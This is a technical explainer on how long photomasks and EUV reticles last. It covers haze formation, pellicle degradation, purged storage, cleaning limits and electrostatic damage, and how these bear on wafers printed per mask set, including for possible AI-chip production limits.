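# How long photomasks and EUV reticles last: degradation, cleaning, requalification and wafers printed per mask set

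## What a mask set is and how its life is measured

A photomask, or reticle, is a flat plate that carries the pattern of one layer of a chip. A machine called a scanner shines light onto the plate and projects the pattern, at a quarter of its size, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film (the resist). Chip factories, or fabs, repeat this step with a different mask for each layer, and the masks for one chip design make up its mask set. Fabs use the same set to print many wafers, until the masks wear out or are damaged, or the chip is no longer made.

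The number of wafers a mask set can print matters to chip makers mostly because of cost. It would also matter for an international agreement that limited the production of AI chips. Inspectors might register masks instead of tracking every wafer, but the register would cap a fab's output only if each mask could print a known and limited number of wafers. Whether masks have such a limit depends on how they wear and how each fab maintains them.

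### From mask to wafer

ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced scanners, describes a scanner as essentially a projector. The pattern on the mask is four times larger than the one on the chip, and lenses or mirrors shrink it on the way to the wafer. The mask is a plate six inches square and about a quarter of an inch thick, according to Intel (2026).

The scanner prints the wafer one rectangle, or field, at a time. On a machine such as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, the field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The pattern on the mask is four times as long and wide, so it can cover 104 by 132 millimetres, most of the plate. Light reaches only a narrow strip of the mask at a time. The mask slides through the light while the wafer moves the opposite way, and when the whole field has printed, the wafer steps to the next position. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives almost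 100 positions per wafer and up to 275 wafers an hour, which works out at more than seven sweeps of the mask every second.

Every field comes from the same mask, so a flaw on the mask repeats in every field. The share of chips lost depends on their size. If a field holds nine small chips, a flaw that ruins one of them ruins a ninth of the output. A graphics processor of 800 square millimetres, the kind used to train large AI models, takes up nearly all of the 858 square millimetres available in a field, so one fatal flaw on the mask ruins every chip on the wafer.

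### Why one chip needs many masks

A chip is built in layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above them, and each layer has its own pattern. Mask makers therefore typically sell masks in sets, with each layer's pattern on a separate mask, according to Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report of a large American mask maker.

The number of masks in a set has grown. *Cost-driven mask strategies considering parametric yield, defectivity, and production volume* (Jeong, Kahng and Progler, 2011) assumes 28 masks for a chip of the 90-nanometre generation, which arrived around 2003, and 33 for the 45-nanometre generation of 2007. NVIDIA says its H100 AI processor needs 89, according to Electronic Design. Intel now puts the number for a leading-edge chip at more than 100.

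A mask set can have more or fewer masks than the chip has layers. When a layer's features are too fine for one exposure, the fab divides the pattern among several masks and prints them one after another, which is called multi-patterning. For a low-volume product, a company can instead put several layers on one mask and have the scanner block all but the layer it needs. Jeong and colleagues studied this option as a way to save on masks. Putting several layers on one mask makes each field smaller, so the wafer needs more exposures.

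Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light prints finer features in one exposure, so it has replaced multi-patterning on some layers. Snyder, Light and Niroomand (2021) reported in *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing* that one EUV level replaces five older masks. They counted about three EUV levels in an improved 7-nanometre process and more than ten in the 5-nanometre generation. A modern set therefore combines EUV masks for the finest layers with longer-wavelength masks for the others. The two types age differently, so no single wear figure describes the whole set.

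### Light through quartz and light off a mirror

The reason for using EUV light at all lies in the formula for the smallest feature a scanner can print, which *EUV mask technologies* (2024) gives as

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the process. The older technology uses deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Its most advanced form, immersion lithography (193i), puts water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to 1.35, and can print features as small as about 38 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

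A 193 nm mask works like a stencil. A thin patterned film (chromium, in the simplest type) covers parts of a transparent quartz plate and blocks the light there, while the rest passes through. A pellicle, which is a thin polymer membrane on a frame, sits a few millimetres above the pattern. It catches dust that would otherwise land on the mask and keeps it too far out of focus to print. In *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, a Semiconductor Engineering discussion among four mask specialists, Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the software company D2S, said that these pellicles last a long time and that everyone uses them.

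Nearly all materials, including quartz, absorb EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror. Its base is a material that barely expands with heat. The base carries 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each layer a few nanometres thick, which together reflect EUV light. A ruthenium capping layer, typically about 2.5 nanometres thick, covers the mirror. On top of the cap is the absorber, a patterned film that stops the light. The mask measured and simulated in *The refined EUV mask model* (Makhotkin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) had an absorber made of tantalum compounds.

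The ruthenium capping layer matters a good deal for the mask's life because a damaged mirror, unlike a pellicle, cannot be replaced. Ruthenium resists oxidation and is largely unaffected by the etch that cuts the absorber. *Time-frequency analysis assisted reconstruction of ruthenium optical constants* (2021) lists longer mirror life and protection during repair and cleaning as reasons for using it.

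Air absorbs EUV light too, so the mask works in a vacuum with a little hydrogen, which helps keep the optics clean. The scanner's designers at first expected the mask to work without a pellicle. Gallagher, Wood and colleagues called this a dramatic shift in *A lifetime study of EUV masks* (2010), because fabs would have to clean the mask after exposure, whereas a transparent pellicle had protected the older type for its lifetime.

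EUV pellicles now exist. ASML's *The EUV pellicle indistinguishable from magic* describes a membrane 13 nanometres thick that can withstand up to 500 degrees Celsius. But light crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to the mirror and back, so one that transmits 90% on each pass leaves 81% of the light, and the scanner needs more time for each wafer. In the Semiconductor Engineering discussion, Ezequiel Russell, who directs mask technology at the memory maker Micron, said this loss of throughput makes pellicles unworkable there. Micron uses its EUV masks without pellicles, cleans them more often, and keeps duplicates so that the scanners can continue printing when a mask is unavailable.

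That practice suits memory chips, which have spare cells that can replace broken ones. The lithographer Harry Levinson said in the same discussion that the maker of an 800-square-millimetre graphics processor would probably want a pellicle. Micron's experience with bare masks may therefore be a poor guide to how a fab treats masks for AI chips.

### From delivery to retirement

A mask's life starts at the mask shop, which writes the pattern onto a blank plate, develops and etches it, inspects the result against the customer's design, repairs what it can and cleans the plate. The shop then mounts a pellicle if the customer wants one, inspects the mask a final time and ships it. For much of its business, Photronics takes between one day and three weeks from order to shipment, so a fab that loses a mask can usually get another copy soon, though the backlog for some products can stretch to two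 or three months.

The fab inspects the mask on arrival because it may have picked up dirt on the way. KLA, an American maker of inspection machines, sells equipment for this check and later ones. The mask enters production once test prints have shown that it gives the right pattern. It goes back into storage between batches. Each time it goes into the scanner, it is exposed to light and handling and may pick up a stray particle.

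After a number of such cycles, the fab pulls the mask for requalification, which checks whether it can still be used to print product. The fab can scan the mask directly with an inspection machine, or expose a wafer and search it for defects that recur at the same place in every field. KLA recommends combining both methods for EUV masks. Engineers use the results to decide whether the mask returns to production or goes for cleaning or repair.

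According to Photronics' *Our Services*, technicians service a mask with a pellicle by removing the old pellicle, cleaning the surface, inspecting the pattern again, repairing most kinds of damage and mounting a pellicle. A phase-shift mask has a film that lets a little light through out of step with the rest, which sharpens edges. For these masks, technicians also remeasure how much light the film transmits and how much it shifts the phase. An EUV mask without a pellicle skips the pellicle steps but still needs an inspection before it prints again. A mask that has been stored for years may go through much the same process before it is used again.

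A mask is retired when servicing can no longer bring it back within its limits, or when replacing it would cost less than maintaining it. Many masks go out of use before then because the design changes or the product stops selling.

### How a fab can tell that a mask is failing

The most direct sign that a mask has degraded is a shift in critical dimension (CD), the width of the smallest features whose size the fab must control. Lines on the wafer come out too wide or too narrow, either everywhere or in one part of the field. The cause may be a change in the shape of the mask pattern or in the amount of light reaching the resist. The amount of light affects line width because the edge of a printed line falls where the dose crosses the resist's threshold.

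For this reason fabs also watch transmission on 193 nm masks and reflectivity on EUV masks. Haze, a deposit that grows on a mask during exposure or storage, lowers transmission, and oxidation or carbon on the mirror lowers reflectivity. If the loss is even, the fab can offset it with a longer exposure, but it then prints fewer wafers an hour. A patchy loss is much harder to correct because different parts of the field need different doses.

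Printable defects are particles, pits or missing bits of pattern large enough to appear on the wafer. Many flaws on a mask never print, and size alone does not determine which ones do. A special microscope can image a suspect spot under the same optical conditions as the scanner to show what would print. *EUV mask technologies* describes using this microscope to verify repairs.

The broadest measure is the process window, the range of focus and dose within which the printed pattern stays within tolerance. No scanner holds focus and dose perfectly steady, so production needs some margin. A worn mask may still print well at the best setting but fail at a slightly different one. The window narrows before chips begin to fail, so it is a useful early warning, but measuring it takes test exposures at different settings.

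No universal threshold applies to any of these. A mask for coarse upper wiring can drift by an amount that would disqualify a mask for the transistor layer, and a memory maker can tolerate defects that the maker of a large processor cannot. Two fabs could therefore reasonably retire identical masks at quite different ages.

### Three meanings of "lifetime"

Some published figures count wafers and others count fields. A wafer pass is one wafer exposed once with one mask, and it contains as many field exposures as the wafer has fields. CDRinfo's *SPIE* (2018) reports that the scanner in a 2018 ASML demonstration exposed 96 fields per wafer. At that rate, 10,000 wafer passes amount to 960,000 field exposures, so confusing the two units produces an error of nearly a hundredfold. If each mask prints once per wafer, every wafer adds one pass to each mask, even when the chip needs 89 masks.

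Even in the right unit, "lifetime" can refer to three different quantities.

**The service interval** is the number of wafer passes between cleanings or pellicle changes. For bare EUV masks, it depends largely on particle contamination. Chen's *Mask Contamination* cites an ASML target of one new particle on the mask per 10,000 wafers, or about a week of use, and a more recent Micron assumption of one per 20,000. Fujimura's remark that an EUV pellicle might need replacing once a week also refers to this interval. In both cases, the mask returns to use after being cleaned or given a new pellicle.

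**Total endurance** is the number of wafer passes a mask can make before no service can restore it. For bare EUV masks, engineers often express it in cleanings. *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects* reports that masks are expected to withstand up to 100 cleaning cycles, but this is a target and doesn't show that masks in production reach it. If a mask runs for s wafer passes between cleanings and stays usable after k cleanings, its endurance is roughly s × (k + 1). This estimate holds only if cleaning limits the mask's life, because exposure can also age a mask and an electrostatic discharge can ruin one on its first day.

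**Product demand** is the number of wafers the chip maker wants. If it needs only 2,000 wafers of a product, it retires the masks after 2,000 passes each, perhaps in excellent condition. The fab's records would then show how briefly the masks were used, but not how long they could have lasted.

Cost models need a figure for mask endurance and may assume one. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the mask set was rebuilt after every 86,000 exposures, or 1,000 wafers with 86 fields each. They chose the figure to compare the costs of different mask layouts and did not run any masks to failure. A reader who took it for a measured limit would expect a set to wear out after 1,000 wafers, a tenth of what ASML's particle target allows between two cleanings of a bare EUV mask.

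## Haze and pellicle damage on 193 nm masks

The pellicle on a 193 nm mask keeps dust out of focus, but it can't stop haze from growing on the mask beneath it. Haze became a serious problem when fabs adopted 193 nm light in the 2000s. The same light also slowly wears away the pellicle. A mask normally survives both problems, because a mask shop can clean off the haze and mount a new pellicle. But both make the mask need servicing more often, and each extra cleaning shortens its total life.

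### How ammonium sulfate haze forms

The most common haze is ammonium sulfate. Some of the ammonium and sulfate ions that form it are already on the mask when it reaches the fab. Mask shops traditionally remove organic dirt with a mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide, and other cleaning solutions contain ammonia. Rinsing removes most of the residue but leaves a trace on the quartz and the patterned film.

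More ions arrive with the air. Fabs keep masks in plastic boxes called pods, whose doors don't seal completely. Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier (*Reticle haze control*, 2010) measured the leak on a commercial pod. Ammonia entered at a rate equivalent to 12 cubic centimetres of room air per minute, and sulfur dioxide, which supplies the sulfate, at a rate equivalent to 5. The pod's plastic, the pellicle and its glue also give off vapours. Franklin Kalk of the mask maker DuPont Photomasks told Levenson (*Haze and sun for mask symposium*, 2008) that removing the glue when replacing a pellicle leaves sulfate on the surface, which helps the next haze to form.

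*Haze control* (Solid State Technology, 2004) reports that DuPont's engineers found residues on a mask and contaminants in the air can each cause haze. They monitored customers' masks and found growth all over the glass side after less than 1 kilojoule of total exposure. Fabs had missed it because they routinely inspected the patterned side, through the pellicle. Chemical analysis identified ammonium sulfate. The engineers then reproduced the haze with a laser in the lab. They exposed one specially cleaned mask while directing contaminated air over its edges only, and one ordinarily cleaned mask in air with no detectable sulfates or amines (compounds related to ammonia). Haze grew on both masks in different patterns, and a mask with both sources of contamination showed the two patterns overlapping. A fab therefore needs both thorough rinsing and clean air to prevent haze.

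At ordinary levels of contamination, crystals also need water and light to grow. Water speeds up the reaction. In experiments that Kishkovich and colleagues summarise, haze formed much more slowly in dry air, even with five to ten times the usual contamination. Photons at 193 nanometres carry enough energy to break chemical bonds and start the reaction, although in 2010 researchers had still not established exactly how.

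The ions then gather into crystals. According to *Rapid and precise monitor of reticle haze* (Zavecz and Kasprowicz, 2007), growth starts at sites such as the edges of chromium lines, repaired parts of the pattern, and flaws in the quartz. The crystals grow with continued use until they disturb enough light to change the printed pattern.

### Why a contaminated mask may show no haze

A mask can carry ammonium and sulfate ions and still print perfectly, because the ions are too small to affect the light until they come together. *Healthy photomask industry confronts data, RET challenges* (Solid State Technology, 2006) covers a 2006 symposium where a team from the Japanese mask maker DNP explained why haze appears suddenly. Small clusters of ammonium sulfate are unstable until the concentration on the surface is high enough, and then they survive and grow quickly. A mask can therefore pass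 an inspection with no visible defects and deteriorate soon afterwards.

Haze also has a threshold in accumulated light dose, which depends on how contaminated the surface is. A threshold measured on one mask is therefore a poor predictor for a mask with a different cleaning history. The dependence on light also helps explain why masks that transmit more light haze more readily.

Researchers have disagreed about how much light matters. The DNP team found that ultraviolet exposure had little effect and that airborne sulfate determined how fast haze formed. Another group, cited by Kishkovich and colleagues, saw no haze on masks kept in the dark from the start, but found that haze kept growing in the dark once a mask had received enough light. Haze has also formed without light on much dirtier surfaces. These findings are compatible if light reduces the amount of residue needed for crystals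 to form. If so, a fab can't predict haze from the number of wafers alone, because time in storage also matters.

Storage can use up the margin quickly. DNP put sulfate in typical storage air at 0.13 parts per billion and calculated a storage life of 40 days, even for masks cleaned without sulfuric acid. For a year of safe storage, it recommended less than 0.01 parts per billion. The two figures are consistent if sulfate builds up in proportion to its concentration in the air, since a thirteenth of the sulfate would then give thirteen times the life, or about 520 days. Kishkovich and colleagues also estimated roughly 40 days for a perfectly clean mask in an unprotected pod, but they assumed 0.3 parts per billion in the room outside. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are estimates for particular conditions. A different pod could change the answer considerably, because pod designs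 may differ tenfold in how fast they let contaminants in.

Haze can become harmful sooner on masks with smaller features. A crystal half as wide contains an eighth of the material, so if a crystal that size is large enough to print, haze can reach a harmful size eight times sooner. Kishkovich and colleagues used this reasoning to compare masks for the 65-nanometre and 32-nanometre generations. This rough scaling argument assumes that crystals gain mass at the same rate on both masks.

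### Organic haze

Organic haze often appears before a new mask has printed 10 wafers, as 10,000 or more particles, each under 100 nanometres across. It disappears permanently after about 10,000 wafers. According to Kishkovich and colleagues, engineers most often blame vapours from the pellicle and the glue on its frame, but this explanation is arguable.

Ammonium sulfate haze gets worse with use, so the mask eventually has to come out for cleaning. Organic haze clears with use, but cleaning may start it again because the mask comes back with a new pellicle and glue. A fab that finds particles on a nearly new mask therefore needs to know what they are made of before deciding whether to clean it.

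### What haze does to printed wafers

Haze is best known for gradually reducing transmission. A higher dose can only partly offset this loss because haze is patchy. If the fab raises the dose to suit the worst patch, it overexposes the clean areas, and line widths vary more across the chip.

Haze starts doing damage before the overall dose has to change. Zavecz and Kasprowicz explain that it begins in patches, and that its crystals scatter and bend light, which can disturb features two micrometres or more away. This narrows the process window of those features, so ordinary scanner variation is enough to spoil them. Fabs that kept using a hazed mask until rework or lost capacity became intolerable had already been losing chips. Zavecz's company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software that detects haze early from wafer measurements, but the optical argument doesn't depend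 on the product.

Haze does not make a mask fail at a single moment, so a published figure for "wafers before haze" depends on whether the fab counts wafers up to the first visible crystals, the first printable defect or the first unacceptable loss of yield.

### Cleaner masks

Mask makers first tried to leave less sulfate on the mask. DuPont's experiments had suggested that a 193 nm mask should carry no more than about a tenth of the residue allowed on a mask for the older 248 nm light. To check such small amounts, a laboratory soaks the mask in very pure water and measures the ions that dissolve.

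Graham and McDonald (2008), in *Photomask cleaning process improvement to minimize ArF haze*, reduced residual sulfate to 0.2 nanograms per square centimetre, which they considered well below the critical level for haze. (ArF, for argon fluoride, is the laser that produces 193 nm light.) They found that the final clean alone was not enough, so the mask shop had to control every step that strips resist or cleans the plate. The process also had to keep line widths, transmission and phase shift within their limits, since a harsh clean can damage the pattern while removing sulfate. Masks treated this way printed large numbers of wafers without haze.

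A later method combines 172-nanometre ultraviolet light with a hot-water rinse. *Ultra-Trace Sulfate Ion Removal on Photomasks for Haze Reduction* (2016) reports that it left 50% less sulfate than traditional cleaning on a molybdenum-silicon film, the kind used on phase-shift masks, and 80% less on quartz. Neither percentage converts directly into a longer mask life, because the benefit depends on how far above or below the haze threshold the surface started.

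Removing sulfuric acid from the cleaning process reduced residues drastically but extended mask life only marginally, partly because vapours from the pellicle combined with leftover ammonium to form haze near the frame. Mask makers then tried changing the mask surface. Baking the mask to drive off water raised the light dose needed to form haze near the pellicle by a factor of 2.5, and a chemical treatment raised it by a factor of 4. At the 2008 symposium, Jaehyuck Choi of Samsung described a cleaning procedure that left a protective layer of unknown nature. According to Levenson, this layer slowed haze even when contaminants were present.

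*Haze growth on reticles* (McDonald, Chalom and colleagues, 2009) described a treatment, developed at a joint mask centre of Micron and Photronics, that left phase-shift masks free of haze after very heavy exposure and usable for the rest of their lives. But *Preliminary results for photomask haze mitigation in a fab environment* (2010) noted that no available process could stop every instance of haze, so mask shops and fabs would still need a way to remove it, preferably without taking off the pellicle. These claims can both be true, because a treatment that works on the masks in one trial may still fail occasionally across many fabs and suppliers.

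### Dry storage and the Inotera trial

The other approach is to keep the mask dry, which fabs do by purging its pod with very clean, dry gas. An early trial took place at Inotera, a Taiwanese memory maker that had been losing masks to frequent cleaning and inspection. Each cleaning shortened a mask's life, and Inotera sometimes had to buy duplicate sets to keep production going. The only account of the trial is *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*, published by Entegris, which sold the storage system.

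The aim was to print up to 20,000 wafers with a mask before it first needed cleaning. The new system purged each pod with extremely clean dry air while the mask waited in storage. A purifier inside the pod absorbed contaminants while the mask travelled to the scanner. Entegris compared the average number of wafers between cleanings under four conditions:

- standard storage in a competitor's pod
- an Entegris pod with an intermittent purge
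- a competitor's pod in a cabinet filled with nitrogen
- the new Entegris pod with a continuous purge of dry air

Storage in nitrogen and simple purging both improved on the original conditions. Entegris says the complete system performed more than four times as well, but it is unclear whether the comparison is with standard storage or with the other remedies. The company's chart only goes up to 50,000 wafers, so if the fourfold gain is over standard storage, masks stored that way must have lasted fewer than about 12,500 wafers between cleanings. Inotera raised its target to 70,000 wafers and decided to use the system for all phase-shift masks in a new fab from June 2007.

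The adoption suggests that Inotera saw a real benefit, but the trial can't show what caused it because the best-performing condition differed from standard storage in the pod, the gas and the purifier. The account also doesn't give the number of masks or the spread of results, so readers can't tell how much the average depended on a few good masks.

The intermittent purge failed because it kept the storage robot too busy and slowed production. Kishkovich and colleagues, who also worked for Entegris, later gave a physical reason to avoid it. A pod's plastic holds about a gram of water and releases it slowly. Drying the pod takes around 10 hours, drying the space under the pellicle takes longer, and humidity is still falling after 100 hours. A stronger flow of gas doesn't help, because drying is limited by how fast the plastic releases water. Once the purge stops, moisture returns much faster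 through the gap around the door. Kishkovich's team therefore recommended a continuous purge and short trips between the storage cabinet and the scanner.

Other production evidence supports the basic method. Tseng, Chiou and colleagues (2009) studied purged pods at a factory making DRAM, the main type of computer memory. In their earlier work, more than 20 masks averaged over 100,000 wafers before cleaning, and the best reached 150,000. With pods made of a plastic that gives off less vapour, and nozzles that spread the gas more evenly, the average rose above 170,000 and the maximum to 300,000. The new pods also used less gas. The team found no significant difference between nitrogen and extremely clean dry air. The main arguments for the dry air that Entegris sold are therefore safety and cost, since nitrogen can suffocate workers and, by the company's estimate, costs four to ten times as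 much.

Kishkovich and colleagues reported that by 2010 some memory fabs had printed 200,000 to 300,000 wafers without haze on the patterned side of the mask, and some logic fabs had printed more than 50,000. In some cases the number of wafers printed between cleanings had risen almost a hundredfold. A supplier chose these successful examples, so they show what good storage can achieve but are weaker evidence about the average fab. The logic figure is more relevant to AI processors. It may be lower because logic fabs make many different products and leave each mask in storage for longer, but Kishkovich and colleagues don't test this.

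### How 193 nm light damages the pellicle

Once haze is under control, the pellicle may become the next limit on a mask's life. A 193 nm pellicle is a film of fluoropolymer, a fluorine-rich plastic that transmits deep-ultraviolet light. The manufacturer chooses a thickness at which reflections from the film's two faces largely cancel, to maximize transmission. Sakurai, Shirasaki and colleagues (1999) reported a peak transmission above 99.5% in *Pellicle for ArF excimer laser photolithography*.

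The laser gradually etches the pellicle film, making it thinner and rougher but leaving it chemically the same plastic. As the thickness moves away from its chosen value, the reflections cancel less well and transmission falls. *Optical Investigation of Deep Ultraviolet Degradation of Pellicles* (Cheon, Choi and colleagues, 2010) reports that the film thinned first and, after longer exposure, also began to absorb more light. The film thinned unevenly near the border of the exposed area, which could distort the pattern there in a way that simply changing the dose would not correct.

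Even small losses in pellicle transmission change line widths. In *Impact of pellicle damage on patterning characteristics in ArF lithography*, Miyazaki, Uematsu and Ogawa (1999) estimated that a 1% change in transmission shifts the critical dimension by 0.6 nanometres, but they considered the latest pellicles durable enough, with a life of more than a year. *Laser-induced damage in pellicles at 193 nm* (1992) tested pellicles designed for 248-nanometre light. Prolonged exposure at 193 nanometres thinned the films until they ruptured, but extrapolating to the weaker pulses expected in production suggested that they would change little for several years.

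Sakurai and colleagues estimated that their pellicle would survive 70,000 joules per square centimetre, or 480,000 wafers at about 0.15 joules per square centimetre each. A fab that uses more light per wafer would get fewer. Seo, Ryu and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Evaluation for EAPSM life time by ArF pellicle characteristic* that fabs printing 300-millimetre wafers expose more and larger fields at higher energy than older fabs did. They ranked pellicle durability among the most important factors in the life of a phase-shift mask.

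The doses in the dry-storage studies suggest that masks can reach the pellicle's limit without developing printable haze. The most heavily used mask of Tseng and colleagues had a reported dose of 1.2 million joules per square centimetre and no printable haze. They probably counted the dose at the wafer, since the figure is 17 times what the pellicle should survive. The scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold in each direction, which concentrates the light up to sixteenfold, so the mask itself would have received at least 75,000 joules per square centimetre. That is slightly more than the estimated life of the 1999 pellicle. If so, better storage meant that the mask next needed service when the pellicle wore out, rather than when haze appeared.

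### Why fabs sent masks back

Industry surveys from the same years fit this account. SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, surveyed mask manufacturers each year and included questions about returned masks. The 11 companies in the 2012 survey accounted for more than 96% of the masks shipped, according to *Mask industry assessment trend analysis* (Chan, 2012).

The 2006 assessment reported a tenfold increase in returns of 193 nm masks because of growing defects, the category that includes haze. Mask engineers have also cited the surveys for a different comparison, that haze was ten times as common on 193 nm masks as on 248 nm masks. Either way, the problem was concentrated in the newer masks. The industry then shipped about 700,000 masks a year, most of them for much coarser features.

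According to Levenson, Gregory Hughes of SEMATECH reported that by 2008 pellicle damage from exposure had become the leading cause of 193 nm mask returns. Better haze control could explain the change, because pellicles receive more light when masks stay clean for longer. The survey doesn't establish this, and the number of masks with worn pellicles may instead have grown because 193 nm production expanded. Cleaning off haze also sometimes revealed a "sun effect", in which the image was brighter at the centre of the mask than at its edges. One engineer suggested that chromium creeping into the clear parts of the pattern might be the cause.

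A returned mask was not necessarily retired, because pellicle replacement was already routine and the mask normally went back to the fab afterwards. The surveys therefore rank the reasons for servicing masks but do not report how many wafers a mask printed before retirement.

### Haze since 2010

Purged storage is now an established method. The patent *Pellicle mounting method and apparatus* describes foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) storing masks in inert gas and purging them to slow haze. Any fab that maintains its storage well can probably match the long service intervals of 2009 and 2010. But those figures are more than fifteen years old, and newer masks have new versions of the problem.

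Haze suddenly increased at one flash memory fab when the company moved to a new generation of chips with features between 20 and 40 nm. *Characterization and reduction of pellicle degradation due to haze formation* (Penley and Bekka, 2017) reports that the pellicles on the fab's masks were degrading as the haze grew. The fab redesigned the pellicle frame to leave more room between the pattern and the pellicle's edge. Haze then grew more slowly, and the masks could take a much larger exposure dose before they needed cleaning and a new pellicle. The solution had little to do with sulfate in the room air, so a fab with excellent storage could have had the same trouble.

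A more recent type of haze comes from the mask's own material. Kuroki, Matsui and Kojima studied phase-shift masks whose patterned film contains molybdenum and silicon in *Evaluation and countermeasures verification of haze on ArF PSM* (2024). They suspected that cleaning solution dissolves some of the molybdenum and leaves it on the surface, where 193 nm light turns it into particles of molybdenum oxide and ammonium molybdate. An accelerated exposure test supported this explanation, producing large amounts of haze on the quartz parts of the mask. Cleaning that removes other haze can therefore lead to this type.

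Kuroki and colleagues then added a layer that protects the film from the cleaning solution. The new masks resisted haze more than four times as well as conventional ones, their line widths changed less under exposure, and they printed equally well. The haze result comes from accelerated tests, so it can't be converted directly into a number of wafers printed in a fab, where storage air and the pellicle also affect how soon haze appears.

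## Electrostatic damage and chromium migration

Damage from an electric field is harder to undo than haze because it alters the metal pattern itself. A strong field can cause a spark that melts part of the pattern, and a much weaker one can slowly move chromium across the glass. Light at 193 nanometres also moves chromium when moisture is present, and the damage looks so much like that from a weak field that engineers can easily confuse the two.

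### How a field causes a spark

The simplest 193 nm masks carry huge numbers of separate pieces of chromium on quartz, an excellent insulator. When a charged object comes near, its field pushes the electrons in each piece to one side until they cancel the field inside the metal. Each piece then has the same voltage throughout, but that voltage depends on where the piece is in the field.

When an electric field runs along a row of chromium lines, the voltage falls entirely across the gaps between them because none can fall across the metal, as Englisch and Levit explained in *Canary reticle* (2001). Suppose the field is 0.1 volts per micrometre, each line is 99 micrometres long and each gap is 1 micrometre. One line and one gap together span 10 volts. All 10 volts fall across the gap, so the field there is 100 times as strong as it was outside. Sharp corners in the chromium concentrate it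 further.

If the field in the gap is strong enough, electrons escape from the edge of the metal and knock more electrons out of the air molecules. The air then conducts a large current across the gap for a few nanoseconds, and the heat melts or vaporises chromium on either side. The damage most often appears between the pattern and the guard ring, a chromium frame around it, according to the EOS/ESD Association's white paper *Electrostatic Discharge (ESD)/Electrostatic Attraction (ESA) Considerations in Semiconductor Wafer Fab* (2025). The association is an industry body that writes standards for static control.

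A mask can spark without carrying any charge. Montoya, Levit and Englisch (2001) placed masks near a high-voltage electrode, with no electrical contact, and used an antenna to detect the radio pulse that a spark gives off. A mask sparked with as little as 2,000 volts on the electrode. Masks with smaller features sparked at lower voltages.

The team used production masks and a test mask called the Canary, which is deliberately easy to damage so that engineers can find where in a fab masks are at risk. Each of its test structures has a broad chromium pad, which interacts strongly with the field, and a long thin line that ends just short of another piece of chromium. *A Preliminary Study of Characterization Techniques for Reticle ESD Threshold Voltage Measurement* (Razman, Isa and colleagues, 2016) compares such designs and gives their gaps as 1.5 to 4 micrometres. The 2,000-volt result therefore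 can't serve as a safety limit for production masks, whose patterns and gaps vary.

Static charge builds up readily in a cleanroom because the air is dry, the filters remove ions that would otherwise neutralise charge, and many of the objects are insulators. In *Analysis of ESD-Induced Reticle Defects*, Reynolds (1998) traced a yield loss at one factory to multiple discharges that had damaged its mask patterns.

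### Slow migration in weaker fields

An electric field can also move chromium without a spark, a process called electric-field-induced migration (EFM). Gavin Rider, a physicist at Microtome, which makes mask-handling products, identified it in 2003 from hundreds of microscope images of test masks. Engineers had previously mistaken this damage for weak sparking.

Many doubted that solid chromium could move at room temperature, so Rider and Kalkur built a test mask and applied between 1 and 100 volts directly to its features (*Experimental quantification of reticle electrostatic damage below the threshold for ESD*, 2008). This let them control the voltage across each gap and measure the current, which is difficult with an external field.

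No sparks occurred at any voltage. The current rose faster than the voltage. It was larger when the line with the strongest field at its surface was positive, which suggested that positive chromium ions were leaving the metal. An atomic force microscope, which traces a surface with a fine tip, showed that chromium had crossed the glass and built up against the opposite electrode.

Chromium began to migrate at 1 volt across a gap of 1 micrometre, a fifth of the previous estimate. In other measurements, sparks formed on a mask at about 150 volts, so migration can begin in a field more than 100 times weaker than the field that causes a spark. Under electrical stress, line widths on the mask changed by 3 to 6 nanometres per second. The scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold, so one second of this change would alter a printed line by roughly a nanometre.

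A production mask would probably degrade more slowly, because handling exposes it to brief pulses instead of a steady voltage. According to Razman and colleagues' comparison, this test was also run at 50% humidity. The air in a purged pod is much drier, and chromium probably spreads more easily over damp glass.

In weaker electric fields, chromium atoms spread outwards from the base of each line. They form a shallow foot and a film that blocks some light but is too thin for ordinary inspection machines to detect. Stronger fields pull chromium ions across the gap between lines, which changes the shape of the line and can eventually join it to its neighbour.

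EFM is cumulative because the chromium doesn't return when the field disappears. Charge moves within the mask every time the field changes, so a passing charged object stresses the mask both as it approaches and as it leaves. The foot also has a very thin edge, which concentrates later fields even more. A mask that starts out fairly resistant may therefore deteriorate faster as it ages.

Smaller features make EFM a greater concern. In *A need for reassessing risk management in reticle handling* (Semiconductor Digest, 2004), Rider argued that when two lines are closer together, an outside field induces less voltage between them but a stronger field in the gap. Because sparks depend on voltage and EFM depends on field strength, he expected sparks to become rarer and EFM more common. The smallest damage visible in his images changed line widths by ten times what the industry's roadmap allowed.

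Few confirmed cases of EFM in production are public. In one, published in 2008, a mask lowered a fab's yield even though it had passed every routine inspection. Chemical analysis found traces of chromium on glass that should have been clear. Another chip maker lost more than $1 million when EFM repeatedly damaged one sensitive mask. The shortage of cases could mean that EFM is rare, or that fabs seldom recognise it, since confirming the 2008 case required a method that fabs don't routinely use.

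### Tests on phase-shift masks

Those results all come from chromium, but phase-shift masks have a molybdenum-silicon film. Razman, Isa and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization of electrostatic discharge threshold voltage of phase-shift mask reticle*, tested a phase-shift mask and a chromium mask with the same pattern. They raised the voltage across each gap from 0 to 100 V in 0.5 V steps and looked for damage under an optical microscope.

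| Gap | Chromium mask | Phase-shift mask |
|---|---|---|
| 80 nm | Metal began to spread at about 48.5 V, bridged the gap at 77.5 V and vaporised at 78.5 V | No migration or breakdown up to 100 V |
| 110 nm | Air broke down at 75 V; metal bridged the gap at about 88 V and vaporised at 88.5 V | No migration or breakdown up to 100 V |
| 160 nm | No breakdown up to 100 V | No migration or breakdown up to 100 V |

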